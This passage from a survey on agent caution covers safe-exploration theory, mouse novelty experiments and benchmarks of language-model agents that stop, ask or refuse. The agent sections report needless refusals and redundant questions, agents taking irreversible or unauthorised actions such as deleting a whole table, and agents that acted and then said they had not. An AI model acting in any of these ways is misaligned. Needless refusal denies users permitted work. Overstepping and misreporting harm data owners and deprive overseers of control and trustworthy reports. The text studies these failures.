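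Mistaken mentors are harder to detect because regret compares the agent with the mentor. An agent that copies a careless mentor exactly has zero regret. If the mentor's actions are safe 99.9 per cent of the time, the mentor and the agent each have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without an unsafe action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that in high-stakes work the mentor should be almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent. They also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so their guarantee does not cover an operator who answers differently late in a long shift.

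What the agent asks also matters. KnowNo has a person choose among steps a language model proposes, while the agents in these theorems let the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one so complicated that the mentor would never have carried it out. An operator reviewing a robot's 40-step plan for moving chemicals might approve it without noticing that steps 12 and 31 together produce a toxic gas. If asked to move the chemicals, the same operator would probably use a routine that has worked before.

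## Learning when caution can end

An agent that turned back or asked for help at its first traffic cone should not still need to at its hundredth. Its caution should fall as evidence of safety accumulates, but a cautious agent collects little evidence, and none if its gate blocks every attempt. Experiments with mice show how an agent that does make careful attempts can also get stuck.

### Updating a belief about a hazard that never occurs

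Suppose a robot has to work near a humming machine it has never met, and each step near the machine has an unknown probability $h$ of causing harm. The robot can represent what it believes about $h$ with a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet distribution that evidential networks use. Its parameters, $a$ and $b$, act like counts of harmful and safe steps. Each new safe step adds 1 to $b$, so after $n$ safe steps the estimated hazard is

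$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The priors Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both have a mean of 10 per cent. New observations change the first more because it is equivalent to having seen only ten past steps, rather than a hundred.

| Safe steps | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 5% |

If a gate allows normal work once the estimate falls to 5 per cent, the robot with the flexible belief needs ten safe steps and the robot with the rigid belief needs a hundred.

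The flexible belief also starts out more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points against 3 for the rigid one. A gate that adds one standard deviation to the estimate therefore starts with 19 per cent for the flexible belief and 13 per cent for the rigid one. After ten safe steps these figures fall to 9.8 and 11.8 per cent, so the robot with the flexible belief is now the less cautious of the two.

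A run of safe steps can mislead the flexible robot. If the true hazard is 10 per cent, ten steps in a row will be safe about 35 per cent of the time, and the flexible robot will then wrongly halve its estimate. It also reacts more strongly to harm than the rigid robot does. A single harmful step at the start would raise the flexible robot's estimate to 18 per cent, but the rigid robot's to only 11 per cent.

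### Mice and an unfamiliar object

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let mice get used to an open arena over two days, then put a harmless, unfamiliar object in it. The mice could visit the object or ignore it, and software tracked each animal's nose and tail.

In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the object with the nose in front and the tail behind, a posture the researchers interpret as risk assessment. Some mice later let their tails come close to the object too, which the researchers call engagement, but others never did. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second, so the differences between mice were at least partly consistent across days.

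Another nine mice already knew the object but had not encountered it in the arena. They also began with the cautious posture but soon gave it up. So an unexpected object was enough to trigger caution, and unfamiliarity with it made the caution last.

### A model of danger and curiosity

The 26 mice had the same harmless object in front of them, yet some became confident and others did not. Shen and Dayan, in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, explain this with a model in which each mouse weighs an imagined predator against its curiosity. A mouse in the model can stay in a safe "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object, or make a cautious or confident approach. A visit lasts up to four steps. The longer the mouse stays, the more likely it thinks a predator is to detect it:

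$$h_\tau = 1 - \prod_{i=2}^{\tau}(1-\theta_i)$$

Here $h_\tau$ is the hazard, the chance of detection at step $\tau$ of a visit, and $\theta_i$ is the danger that step $i$ adds, which is zero for the first step. The mouse has a separate Beta belief about each $\theta_i$. When it returns to the nest, the hazard drops back to its starting level.

Suppose a mouse starts with the same belief about every $\theta_i$, either Beta(1, 9) or Beta(10, 90), and makes ten safe visits of two steps each.

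| Step of the visit | Hazard at the start | After ten visits, flexible belief | After ten visits, rigid belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 19% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 23% | 26% |

The hazard rises from 10 to 19 per cent but resets when the mouse retreats, so a new visitor has a reason to leave after two steps and come back later. Safe short visits lower the estimated danger of longer ones, since every hazard in the table includes $\theta_2$. A mouse with a flexible belief therefore soon has a reason to stay longer.

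The mouse approaches the object out of curiosity. Near the object, it receives a reward for information, drawn from a limited pool. The pool drains as the mouse learns that the object offers nothing, and slowly refills as the mouse forgets or comes to expect a change. The mouse gains more information per step when it approaches confidently, perhaps because it spends less effort watching for danger, but it is also less likely to escape a predator.

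To see how this produces a change of approach, take some invented figures and ignore the rise in hazard during a visit. Death costs 100 and staying in the nest is worth 0. If a predator detects the mouse, it dies 20 per cent of the time after a cautious approach and 50 per cent after a confident one. The information is worth 3 in a cautious visit and 5.5 in a confident one when curiosity is full. On the first visit, the two approaches are worth

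$$3 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 1, \qquad 5.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.5$$

so the mouse is cautious. The next table follows both kinds of mouse as they gain evidence and lose curiosity.

| Safe steps | Curiosity left | Flexible: cautious | Flexible: confident | Rigid: cautious | Rigid: confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 80% | 1.40 | 1.90 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
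| 30 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.34 | −1.65 |

After ten safe steps, the mouse with the flexible belief does better to approach confidently. The mouse with the rigid belief is still cautious, and after thirty steps it does better to stay in the nest.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan sorted the real mice into three groups by their behaviour and then fitted the model to each animal. The fitted quantities included $\alpha$, the fraction used in conditional value at risk. A mouse with $\alpha = 1$ judges an action by its average outcome, while a mouse with a low $\alpha$ considers only the worst outcomes.

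| Group | Mice | Behaviour | Typical fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Became confident, visited often, then less often | Low hazard for long visits, flexible belief, higher $\alpha$ |
| Intermediate | 5 | Became confident and kept up a steady level of visiting | Between the other two groups |
| Timid | 9 | Never became confident; cautious visits continued at a lower level | High hazard for long visits, rigid belief, lower $\alpha$ |

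The groups began with similar beliefs about the second step of a visit, so they all started with short, cautious visits. They differed in how much danger they expected from staying longer and in how readily that expectation changed.

The timid mice stayed cautious in a harmless arena because their curiosity ran out before their estimate of the danger had fallen far enough. Short visits gave them little evidence about long ones, and they then made fewer short visits. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. It is less complete than the exploration paralysis of a robot that never crosses a boundary, because curiosity recovers. In the invented example, the mouse with the rigid belief makes another cautious visit once its curiosity has recovered to just over half. That visit is also safe, so it lowers the estimate a little more.

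The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with confidence, but the experiment was too short to test this. It also predicts that forcing a mouse to stay near the object would make this happen sooner.

A good fit is limited evidence for the model, because Shen and Dayan fitted nine parameters to each mouse but matched only four or five summary figures, such as the time of the switch to confidence and the average length of a visit. The model also cannot produce visits that get shorter, as those of a few mice did.

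### Pessimism or risk aversion

A mouse may avoid an object because it expects danger or because it gives more weight to whatever danger it expects. Shen and Dayan could not tell these explanations apart, because a more optimistic belief combined with stronger risk aversion often fitted an animal's behaviour just as well.

A single decision shows why. If the worst possible outcome has probability $p$, and $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$, its probability within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases is $p/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the mouse treats death as four times as likely as it believes it to be. A mouse that believes the hazard is 2.5 per cent therefore acts exactly like a risk-neutral mouse that believes it is 10 per cent. Suppose the true hazard is 2.5 per cent and curiosity stays full.

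| Mouse | Believed hazard | $\alpha$ | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, at the start | 10% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Risk-averse, at the start | 2.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pessimistic, after long experience | 2.5% | 1 | 2.50 | 4.25 |
| Risk-averse, after long experience | 2.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The pessimistic mouse becomes confident as experience corrects its belief. The risk-averse mouse stays cautious because its belief was right from the start. In a harmless arena, the two mice would eventually behave alike, because the hazard there is zero and remains zero when multiplied by four.

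The model fitted equally well when Shen and Dayan made every mouse risk-neutral and varied only the beliefs, but it failed when they gave every mouse the same belief and varied only risk attitude, $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ delays the switch to confidence, but it cannot produce a mouse that becomes confident and still never stays for the fourth step. Differences in belief are therefore enough to explain the data, although this doesn't prove that the mice all had the same risk attitude.

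The comparison with the familiar object shows the risk of reading too much into a fitted parameter. Brave mice that knew the object had a higher fitted $\alpha$ than brave mice that did not. Knowing an object should change what a mouse expects from it, but there is no obvious reason for it to change the mouse's general attitude to risk. Some of the difference in $\alpha$ may therefore be a difference in belief.

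An engineer with an over-cautious robot has the same problem. If the robot avoids a corridor because it overestimates the danger, safe trips will correct the estimate, but they may change nothing if the robot is risk-averse. Making a robot that overestimates the danger less risk-averse might get it into the corridor, but it would also take more risk at the top of a staircase, where its estimate may have been correct.

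An engineer can inspect belief and risk attitude when they are separate settings in the software. A neural network that turns images directly into movements may have no such settings, so the engineer has to test its behaviour instead. One test would be to give the robot plenty of experience with a small, known hazard, such as a soft obstacle it occasionally bumps into, and then check whether it is still cautious.

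### A prediction of threat that rises before it falls

Akiti and colleagues explain the same behaviour differently. In their model, a mouse learns to predict threat the way a reinforcement-learning agent learns to predict reward. A new object starts with a default threat value that depends on how intense or conspicuous the object is. With each visit, the threat predicted at the object falls because nothing bad happens there. The threat predicted during the approach moves towards the value at the object, so it rises at first and falls later.

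In a simplified version with invented figures, each prediction moves 30 per cent of the way to its target on every visit. The default threat at the object is 1, and the predicted threat during the approach starts at 0. The mouse stops visiting if the predicted threat during the approach exceeds 0.5.

| Visit | Threat at the object | Threat during the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
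| 3 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

This mouse gets past the peak and comes to treat the object as harmless. If the default were 1.25, the threat during the approach would reach 0.53 after the second visit. The mouse would then stay away, so the prediction would never fall. A modest difference in the default can therefore determine whether an animal engages with the object or avoids it for good.

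Akiti and colleagues add uncertainty to the threat prediction, which explains why even a mouse that predicts little threat starts out cautious. A mouse familiar with the object has already unlearned its default prediction of threat, so it stays cautious only while it is uncertain.

They link the threat signal to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region at the back of one of the brain's centres for choosing actions. Among 15 mice, those with a larger dopamine response to the object spent less time near it and took longer to expose their tails. When the researchers removed the dopamine neurons that supply this region in 17 mice, the animals engaged more often than 17 controls. An earlier paper, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017), found that dopamine there responded strongly to new cues and that the response then declined,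 depending on what the cue predicted. This is roughly how a default value would behave if experience corrected it.

According to Akiti and colleagues, a timid mouse's expectation of threat grows during the first visits even though nothing happens. In Shen and Dayan's model, the expected danger only falls, and the mouse stays away because its curiosity falls faster. Their model also explains why mice retreat and return, why visits get longer, and why timid mice still come back occasionally. Akiti and colleagues have the direct evidence from the brain, but Shen and Dayan point out that the same dopamine signal could set the starting belief or the penalty for danger in their own model. Both accounts predict that a mouse that stays away misses the evidence that would correct its avoidance.

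Animals can also become less cautious without concluding that the threat has gone. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025), thirsty mice fetched water from an arena that contained a "monster", an object that charged noisily back and forth when a mouse crossed an invisible line but never hurt the mice. On the first day, the mice increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over later sessions they reached the water more often, yet they still ran back to the shelter faster than when there was no monster. A robot may likewise return to normal work because the task has become worth the perceived risk, even if its estimate of the risk has hardly changed.

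### Novelty and uncertainty in human choices

In the mouse experiments, the new object was also the one the animals knew least about. Hassall and Hunt (2022), in *Novelty, uncertainty, and the looming horizon*, note that studies of exploration often conflate novelty with uncertainty. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, designed a task to separate them. In a brain scanner, 32 people chose between pairs of slot machines in 20 imaginary casinos, making about 20 choices in each. A machine paid either a dollar or nothing. Its chance of paying was fixed within a casino but reset in the next, so people could become uncertain again about a machine that looked familiar.

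The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of a Beta distribution. The variance is 0.083 for a machine that nobody has tried in the current casino, and it falls to 0.019 after five wins and five losses. It returns to 0.083 at the next casino, although the machine looks no less familiar.

When two machines had similar expected payouts, people tended to choose the newer one but avoid the more uncertain one. As the end of a casino visit approached, they found new machines more attractive and uncertain ones less so. A second group of 79 people showed the same pattern.

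Avoiding uncertainty near the end makes sense, because little time is left to use what a trial reveals. If a robot needs five minutes to check a short cut that would save it one minute a trip, and the short cut has an even chance of being safe, the check saves time on average only if more than ten trips remain. The growing preference for novelty is harder to justify. Cockburn and colleagues propose that people start out overestimating what a new machine will pay, and that novelty also weakens the effect of uncertainty on their choice.

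The researchers could not tell from choices alone whether novelty inflates the expected payout or adds a separate bonus at the moment of choice. In simulations, they could identify the right mechanism from behaviour only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The brain scans fit the inflated expectation better. As with belief and risk attitude in the mice, two different internal causes can produce almost the same behaviour.

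Novelty attracted people in the casino but made the mice careful. The stakes may explain part of this difference, since a slot machine could at worst pay nothing. The human results are therefore weak evidence of how people approach something that might injure them. However, they show that novelty and uncertainty can have opposite effects on the same choice, which a single score for both would hide.

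### Giving an agent the evidence it needs

None of these experiments involved a machine, so their lessons for engineers are inferences, mainly from Shen and Dayan's model. The model suggests that partial exposure can end caution safely if it becomes gradually more demanding. A robot might pass the humming machine at 3 metres, then at 2, then at 1, much as SafeOpt extends a set of safe points. Repeating the easiest trial is not enough. In the example with flexible beliefs, even a million safe two-step visits would leave the hazard of the third step at 10 per cent, because they provide no evidence about $\theta_3$. The designer also has to decide which evidence from one situation applies to another. A robot that drives slowly past the machine may learn that the machine does not move, but not whether the robot could brake in time at full speed.

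A good trial combines low risk with a result that depends on whether the danger is real. Waiting at the far end of the corridor is safe whether or not the machine is dangerous, so the robot learns nothing about the machine from a thousand quiet minutes there. Suppose the robot can instead touch the machine with a cheap plastic rod, risking only the rod, and that each touch would damage the rod half the time if the machine were dangerous and never if it were harmless. Five touches without damage would cut the odds of danger by a factor of 32, lowering the robot's belief that the machine is dangerous from, say, 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

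The belief must also be able to change within the time available. A designer can check this before deploying the robot by simulating a harmless environment and comparing the number of safe trials the robot needs with the number it makes. A robot with the rigid belief needs a hundred safe steps to reach 5 per cent. At one step near the machine each day, this takes more than three months, and it may take much longer if the robot's reward for information about the machine fades. The designer could give the starting belief less weight, or make the reward recover over time so that the robot keeps returning. A lucky run of safe trials can more easily make a flexible belief too optimistic, so this kind of belief is best suited to trials in which a mistake does little damage.

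Even a long safe record can mislead if the danger responds to the agent. Shen and Dayan note that a clever predator would wait to attack until its prey's beliefs had settled. A warehouse robot faces a milder version of this problem if drivers keep well away from it in its first week and then get used to it. Its first hundred safe crossings happened while drivers were being careful, so they may be poor evidence of how those drivers will behave a month later.

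## When language-model agents with tools stop, check or ask

An engineer can count the warehouse robot's crossings and see which situations it has met before. That is much harder with an agent built on a large language model, a network that learns to continue text. Such an agent acts by calling tools, programs that let it send messages, edit files or make purchases. Almost every request it gets is a new sequence of words, but the parts are familiar because the model has trained on a vast amount of text. "Delete the old customer records" is an ordinary request that a novelty detector would not flag, yet carrying it out could destroy data the company must keep by law.

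Uncertainty scores can miss this danger too. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that such scores cover only what the agent already represents as part of its task. An agent that has never considered whether the law protects some records can be 99 per cent sure which of them are old, so its uncertainty score will be low. The flying taxi that located its landing pad perfectly on a burning building had the same problem. Kaur and colleagues rely on argument and earlier literature, and report no experiment of their own.

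### One request, four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to delete old customer records. The agent could be unsure of four things, and each calls for a different response.

| Unsure of | Example | Response that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | "Old" could mean created before 2020 or unused since 2020 | Ask the manager |
| A fact | Some of the customers may still have open orders | Search the order database |
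| The tool's effect | The delete command may also remove linked invoices | Try the command on a copy |
| Permission | The manager may not be allowed to approve permanent deletion | Request approval from someone who can give it |

The agent can't find out what the manager meant by "old" by searching the order database, and the manager may not know what the delete command does to invoices. Learning more about the records doesn't give the agent permission to delete them. The agent therefore can't tell from a single confidence score of 70 per cent which response it needs. In the theorems about mentors, the agent only asks what to do, but this agent also has to choose whom to ask and what to ask about.

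Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a similar scheme based on three kinds of gap. In a specification gap, an operation lacks a required input, and the agent should ask for that input by name. In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm the state of the system, so it should make one limited check and hand over to a person if the result is inconclusive. In an authority gap, nobody has approved a high-impact step, so the agent should state exactly what it is about to do and wait for approval. They cite a failure described by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one record deleted the whole database table.

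Agents sometimes refuse a task when they should request permission. In *DelegationBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 65.6 per cent of 780 cases, asked a question in 22.2 per cent, requested permission in 10.1 per cent and refused in 2.1 per cent. The smaller gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b refused more often, in 7.4 and 9.2 per cent of cases. Two other language models classified the reasons the three agents gave for their 146 refusals, and both attributed 41 of them to missing permission. A user who receives a refusal may give up on a task that only needed approval.

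### Going ahead despite a reason to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a tool that fails, so that the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about the other. A model scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25 per cent.

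| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often went ahead when it should have stopped, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often failed tasks it should have completed. Models stopped most reliably when they lacked a suitable tool and least reliably when two pieces of evidence conflicted.

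The models were no more careful before an action that changes something than before writing a report, though a sensible gate would be. They stopped correctly on 58.5 per cent of the tasks that would have changed data and 61.8 per cent of those that required only information. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent, the agent took the action and then said it had not.

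On some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only while the agent was working. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after the reason had appeared in a tool's output. Either the agent did not recognise what the output meant, or it did and failed to act on it.

### Judging a result useless and searching again

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these two explanations. Their agents answered questions by searching a small set of paragraphs, in at most eight actions. In some runs the researchers broke the search tool so that it returned unrelated paragraphs. The tool could fail throughout, fail from the third result on, or recover after one, two or three failures. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss the questions where the tool recovered, and one that never gave up would waste actions where it didn't.

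To find out whether the agent judged each result useful, they copied the conversation and asked the copy to answer with one word, USEFUL or USELESS. The agent never saw this exchange, so it could not change what the agent did next. For some agents, they collected the answers afterwards by replaying recorded runs.

The seven agents tested were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, which had learned to search by reinforcement learning. When the agents recorded judgments of a broken tool's results, they called 97 to 100 per cent of the results useless. Yet even after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents seldom stopped searching and answered, doing so on at most 7 per cent of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292.

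After the fifth useless result, the three smallest models succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time if they answered and at most 7 per cent if they continued, so the chance that the tool would recover did not justify continuing. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions at that point, but it got 114 right from memory when the software forced it to answer. Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

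### What makes an agent stop

An agent that always answers at its sixth action looks as though it responds to evidence, because by then it has usually seen a long run of useless results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of the same length:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

The agent that watches the clock answers at its sixth action in both histories, so its $\Delta$ is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that stops because it has had many useless results has a positive $\Delta$. A negative $\Delta$ means the agent is more likely to answer when it already has something useful, which can be reasonable. The table shows how $\Delta$ changed with what the researchers told the agent.

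| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| May answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Same, with the budget and a counter | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Budget, with a price for each call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Told to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
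| Shown a running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Software enforces the rule of five | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The instructions mostly changed when the agents stopped, without making them base that decision on the evidence. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55 per cent of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. Agents that knew their budget tended to wait for the deadline before answering. With twice the budget, the three smallest models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to the broken tool, but they succeeded no more often.

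In the last row, the software leaves answering as the only option after five consecutive useless judgments, so a positive $\Delta$ is guaranteed. The improvement in success is more informative. Averaged over all the ways the tool could behave, success rose from 0.50 to 0.60 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.03 to 0.07 for the four models in the table. Stating the budget helped some models as much or more, but they then used every call up to the deadline.

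Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. But it still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the rule would have stopped it, and the rule's benefit for it was not statistically significant over 100 questions. Letting a model reason at length did not fix this problem either. When Qwen3-32B did so, it answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with a broken tool, but it also gave up before getting any real result on 47 per cent of questions where the tool recovered after two failures.

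These agents had no gate that used their judgments, although robot designers often struggle to get a signal as accurate. The limit of five suits a tool that recovers within three failures, and a tool that takes longer would need a different limit. Zhang and colleagues simulated all the failures. When they used misleading paragraphs on the right topic, the agents' judgments became less accurate, but the gap remained.

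### Informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want software outside the model to enforce the pause. They argue that many benchmarks score only the final state of a task, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that checked it, and an agent that stops to check may run out of steps. They call the resulting pressure to proceed "compliance bias" and propose "informed abstention", in which the agent blocks the next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to obtain it.

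The test used 144 simulated requests in personnel management and server administration. Of these, 120 were hazardous because something necessary was missing. The other 24 were safe because they supplied it, and the agent was supposed to go ahead. One group of agents had no special instructions, a second had a written policy on when to pause, and a third had a checkpoint that examined each tool call before it ran. The checkpoint looked for missing inputs, tried to confirm the state of the system, and used a separate GPT-4o model to determine from the conversation whether the user had approved the action. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous requests blocked, then the share of safe ones completed, for four of the seven models.

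| Model | No instructions | Written policy | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

The written policy made GPT-4o block more hazards, but the model then completed only one of the 24 safe requests, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. With the checkpoint, it completed 22. Llama 3.1 8B's extra safety came with more false stops. All the requests came from 24 originals, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote them around the same three gaps that the checkpoint examines. The test therefore can't show how the checkpoint would handle a hazard outside those gaps. With only 24 safe requests, each one also changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

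### Actions taken only to gain evidence

Blocking an action leaves the agent as ignorant as before, unless it can do something to learn more. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply a distinction from cognitive science. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube in the hand only reveals another side. They call the second kind an epistemic action and describe three forms of it. In the deletion example, the agent could:

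- acquire missing evidence, by looking up how long the law requires the company to keep records
- transform evidence it already has, by sorting 40,000 records by the date of the last order
- probe the system, by deleting one dummy record from a copy and checking which invoices disappear

The agent chooses among them, or decides immediately, by the usual value-of-information rule. The paper's own point is about which actions the agent has to choose from. An agent whose software offers only search can't choose to run a trial deletion, however well it estimates the value of one.

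The paper contains no measurements. It proposes a benchmark that would keep the task and the model fixed while adding or removing each form of action. In some tests the agent would be told which action to take, and in others it would only have the action available, to show whether it can recognise what it needs to know. The paper also warns that a probe can alter what it examines, as when a trial deletion on the live database makes the mistake it was meant to prevent.

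### Learning from the actions an agent did not take

Ordinary records can't teach an agent when to ask, because they show only what followed from the action it took. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, filled in the rest with a benchmark called ToolSandbox, which simulates tools and a user. They saved the state of the simulation at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each available kind of action. There were four kinds: ask the user, search, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. In each copy the agent had to take that kind of action for one turn, and then continued as it liked until the task ended. Each of these counterfactual rollouts received a score of

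$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r$$

where $s$ is success at the task, $c$ the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation. Both weights were 1. With invented figures, the deletion example might give:

| Action for one turn | Success | Cost | Unauthorised change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which records to delete | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
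| Search for the company's deletion policy | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Move the records to an archive | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delete them permanently | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

A small language model called SURE-Act learned from 3,115 such outcomes to predict each action's success, cost and error, and to choose the action with the highest score. Its training also penalised it for misjudging the gap between two actions' scores. If searching scored 0.2 higher than asking and SURE-Act predicted a gap of 0.05, the penalty was 0.15. In use, SURE-Act picks the kind of action and the original agent carries it out. If SURE-Act chooses the same kind three times in a row, the original agent takes over permanently.

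SURE-Act raised the benchmark's overall score on 89 families of tasks that were new to it. The gain was 0.058 with Qwen3-4B as the original agent, 0.022 with Qwen3-8B and 0.025 with Qwen3-14B. The first two gains could be due to chance, because their confidence intervals include zero when the researchers resample whole families. In a separate comparison, SURE-Act scored about 0.15 more than rules adapted from two earlier methods, SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act. Those rules overrode the agent at every decision and made it perform worse than it did alone.

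Much of the benefit may come from intervening rarely. Without the rule for handing back control, SURE-Act overrode 93 per cent of the agent's decisions and lowered its score by 0.071. Liu, Jiao and colleagues could not show that SURE-Act's choices beat a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. Shihab and colleagues' gate for asking for advice had a similar weakness.

SURE-Act has serious problems as a safety method. Unauthorised irreversible changes became more frequent in every test of the final system for which the researchers reported them. The weights may be part of the cause, since they give an unauthorised deletion that completes the task the same score as a harmless failure, as in the last two rows of the table. SURE-Act also chose to ask the user at only 0.36 per cent of decisions. In 24 pairs of tasks, the researchers moved a missing fact from the database to the user's private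 knowledge, so that the right response changed from searching to asking, but SURE-Act preferred searching in all 24 pairs.

The paper presents escalation to a person as part of the problem, but none of SURE-Act's four actions escalates. Controllers trained on a second benchmark could hand over the task, and did so at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers attribute this to their having cut each rollout short, because the benchmark gave zero to any rollout that had not ended by itself. Handing over ended the task, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The researchers draw no conclusion from the result, and the choice to escalate remains untested.

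### The cost of needless questions and refusals

An agent can ask more questions without asking better ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that asked for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the simulated users' answers also contradicted the task, and agents that received such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

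Models differ widely in how much they ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks that lack some information, which the agent can ask a person for. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.0. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five on both database and programming tasks. Its questions had a precision of 40 per cent and a recall of 49 per cent, so most of them did not address the missing information, and the agent failed to obtain about half of it. In real use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its programming agent Claude Code pauses to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That comparison does not measure how many of the pauses were useful.

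Models can refuse needlessly even when there is no danger. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, first without tools and then with a tool for a related job, such as looking up the current weather. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of cases. It could name an anemometer without the tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4 per cent, but such instructions also made models use tools less when they needed them.

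Earlier refusals in a conversation can also make an agent more likely to refuse legitimate tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals in an agent's history and then gave it legitimate tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks when its history was clean and 14.8 per cent of them when it contained 20 refusals. Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly changed, refusing 0.8 per cent.

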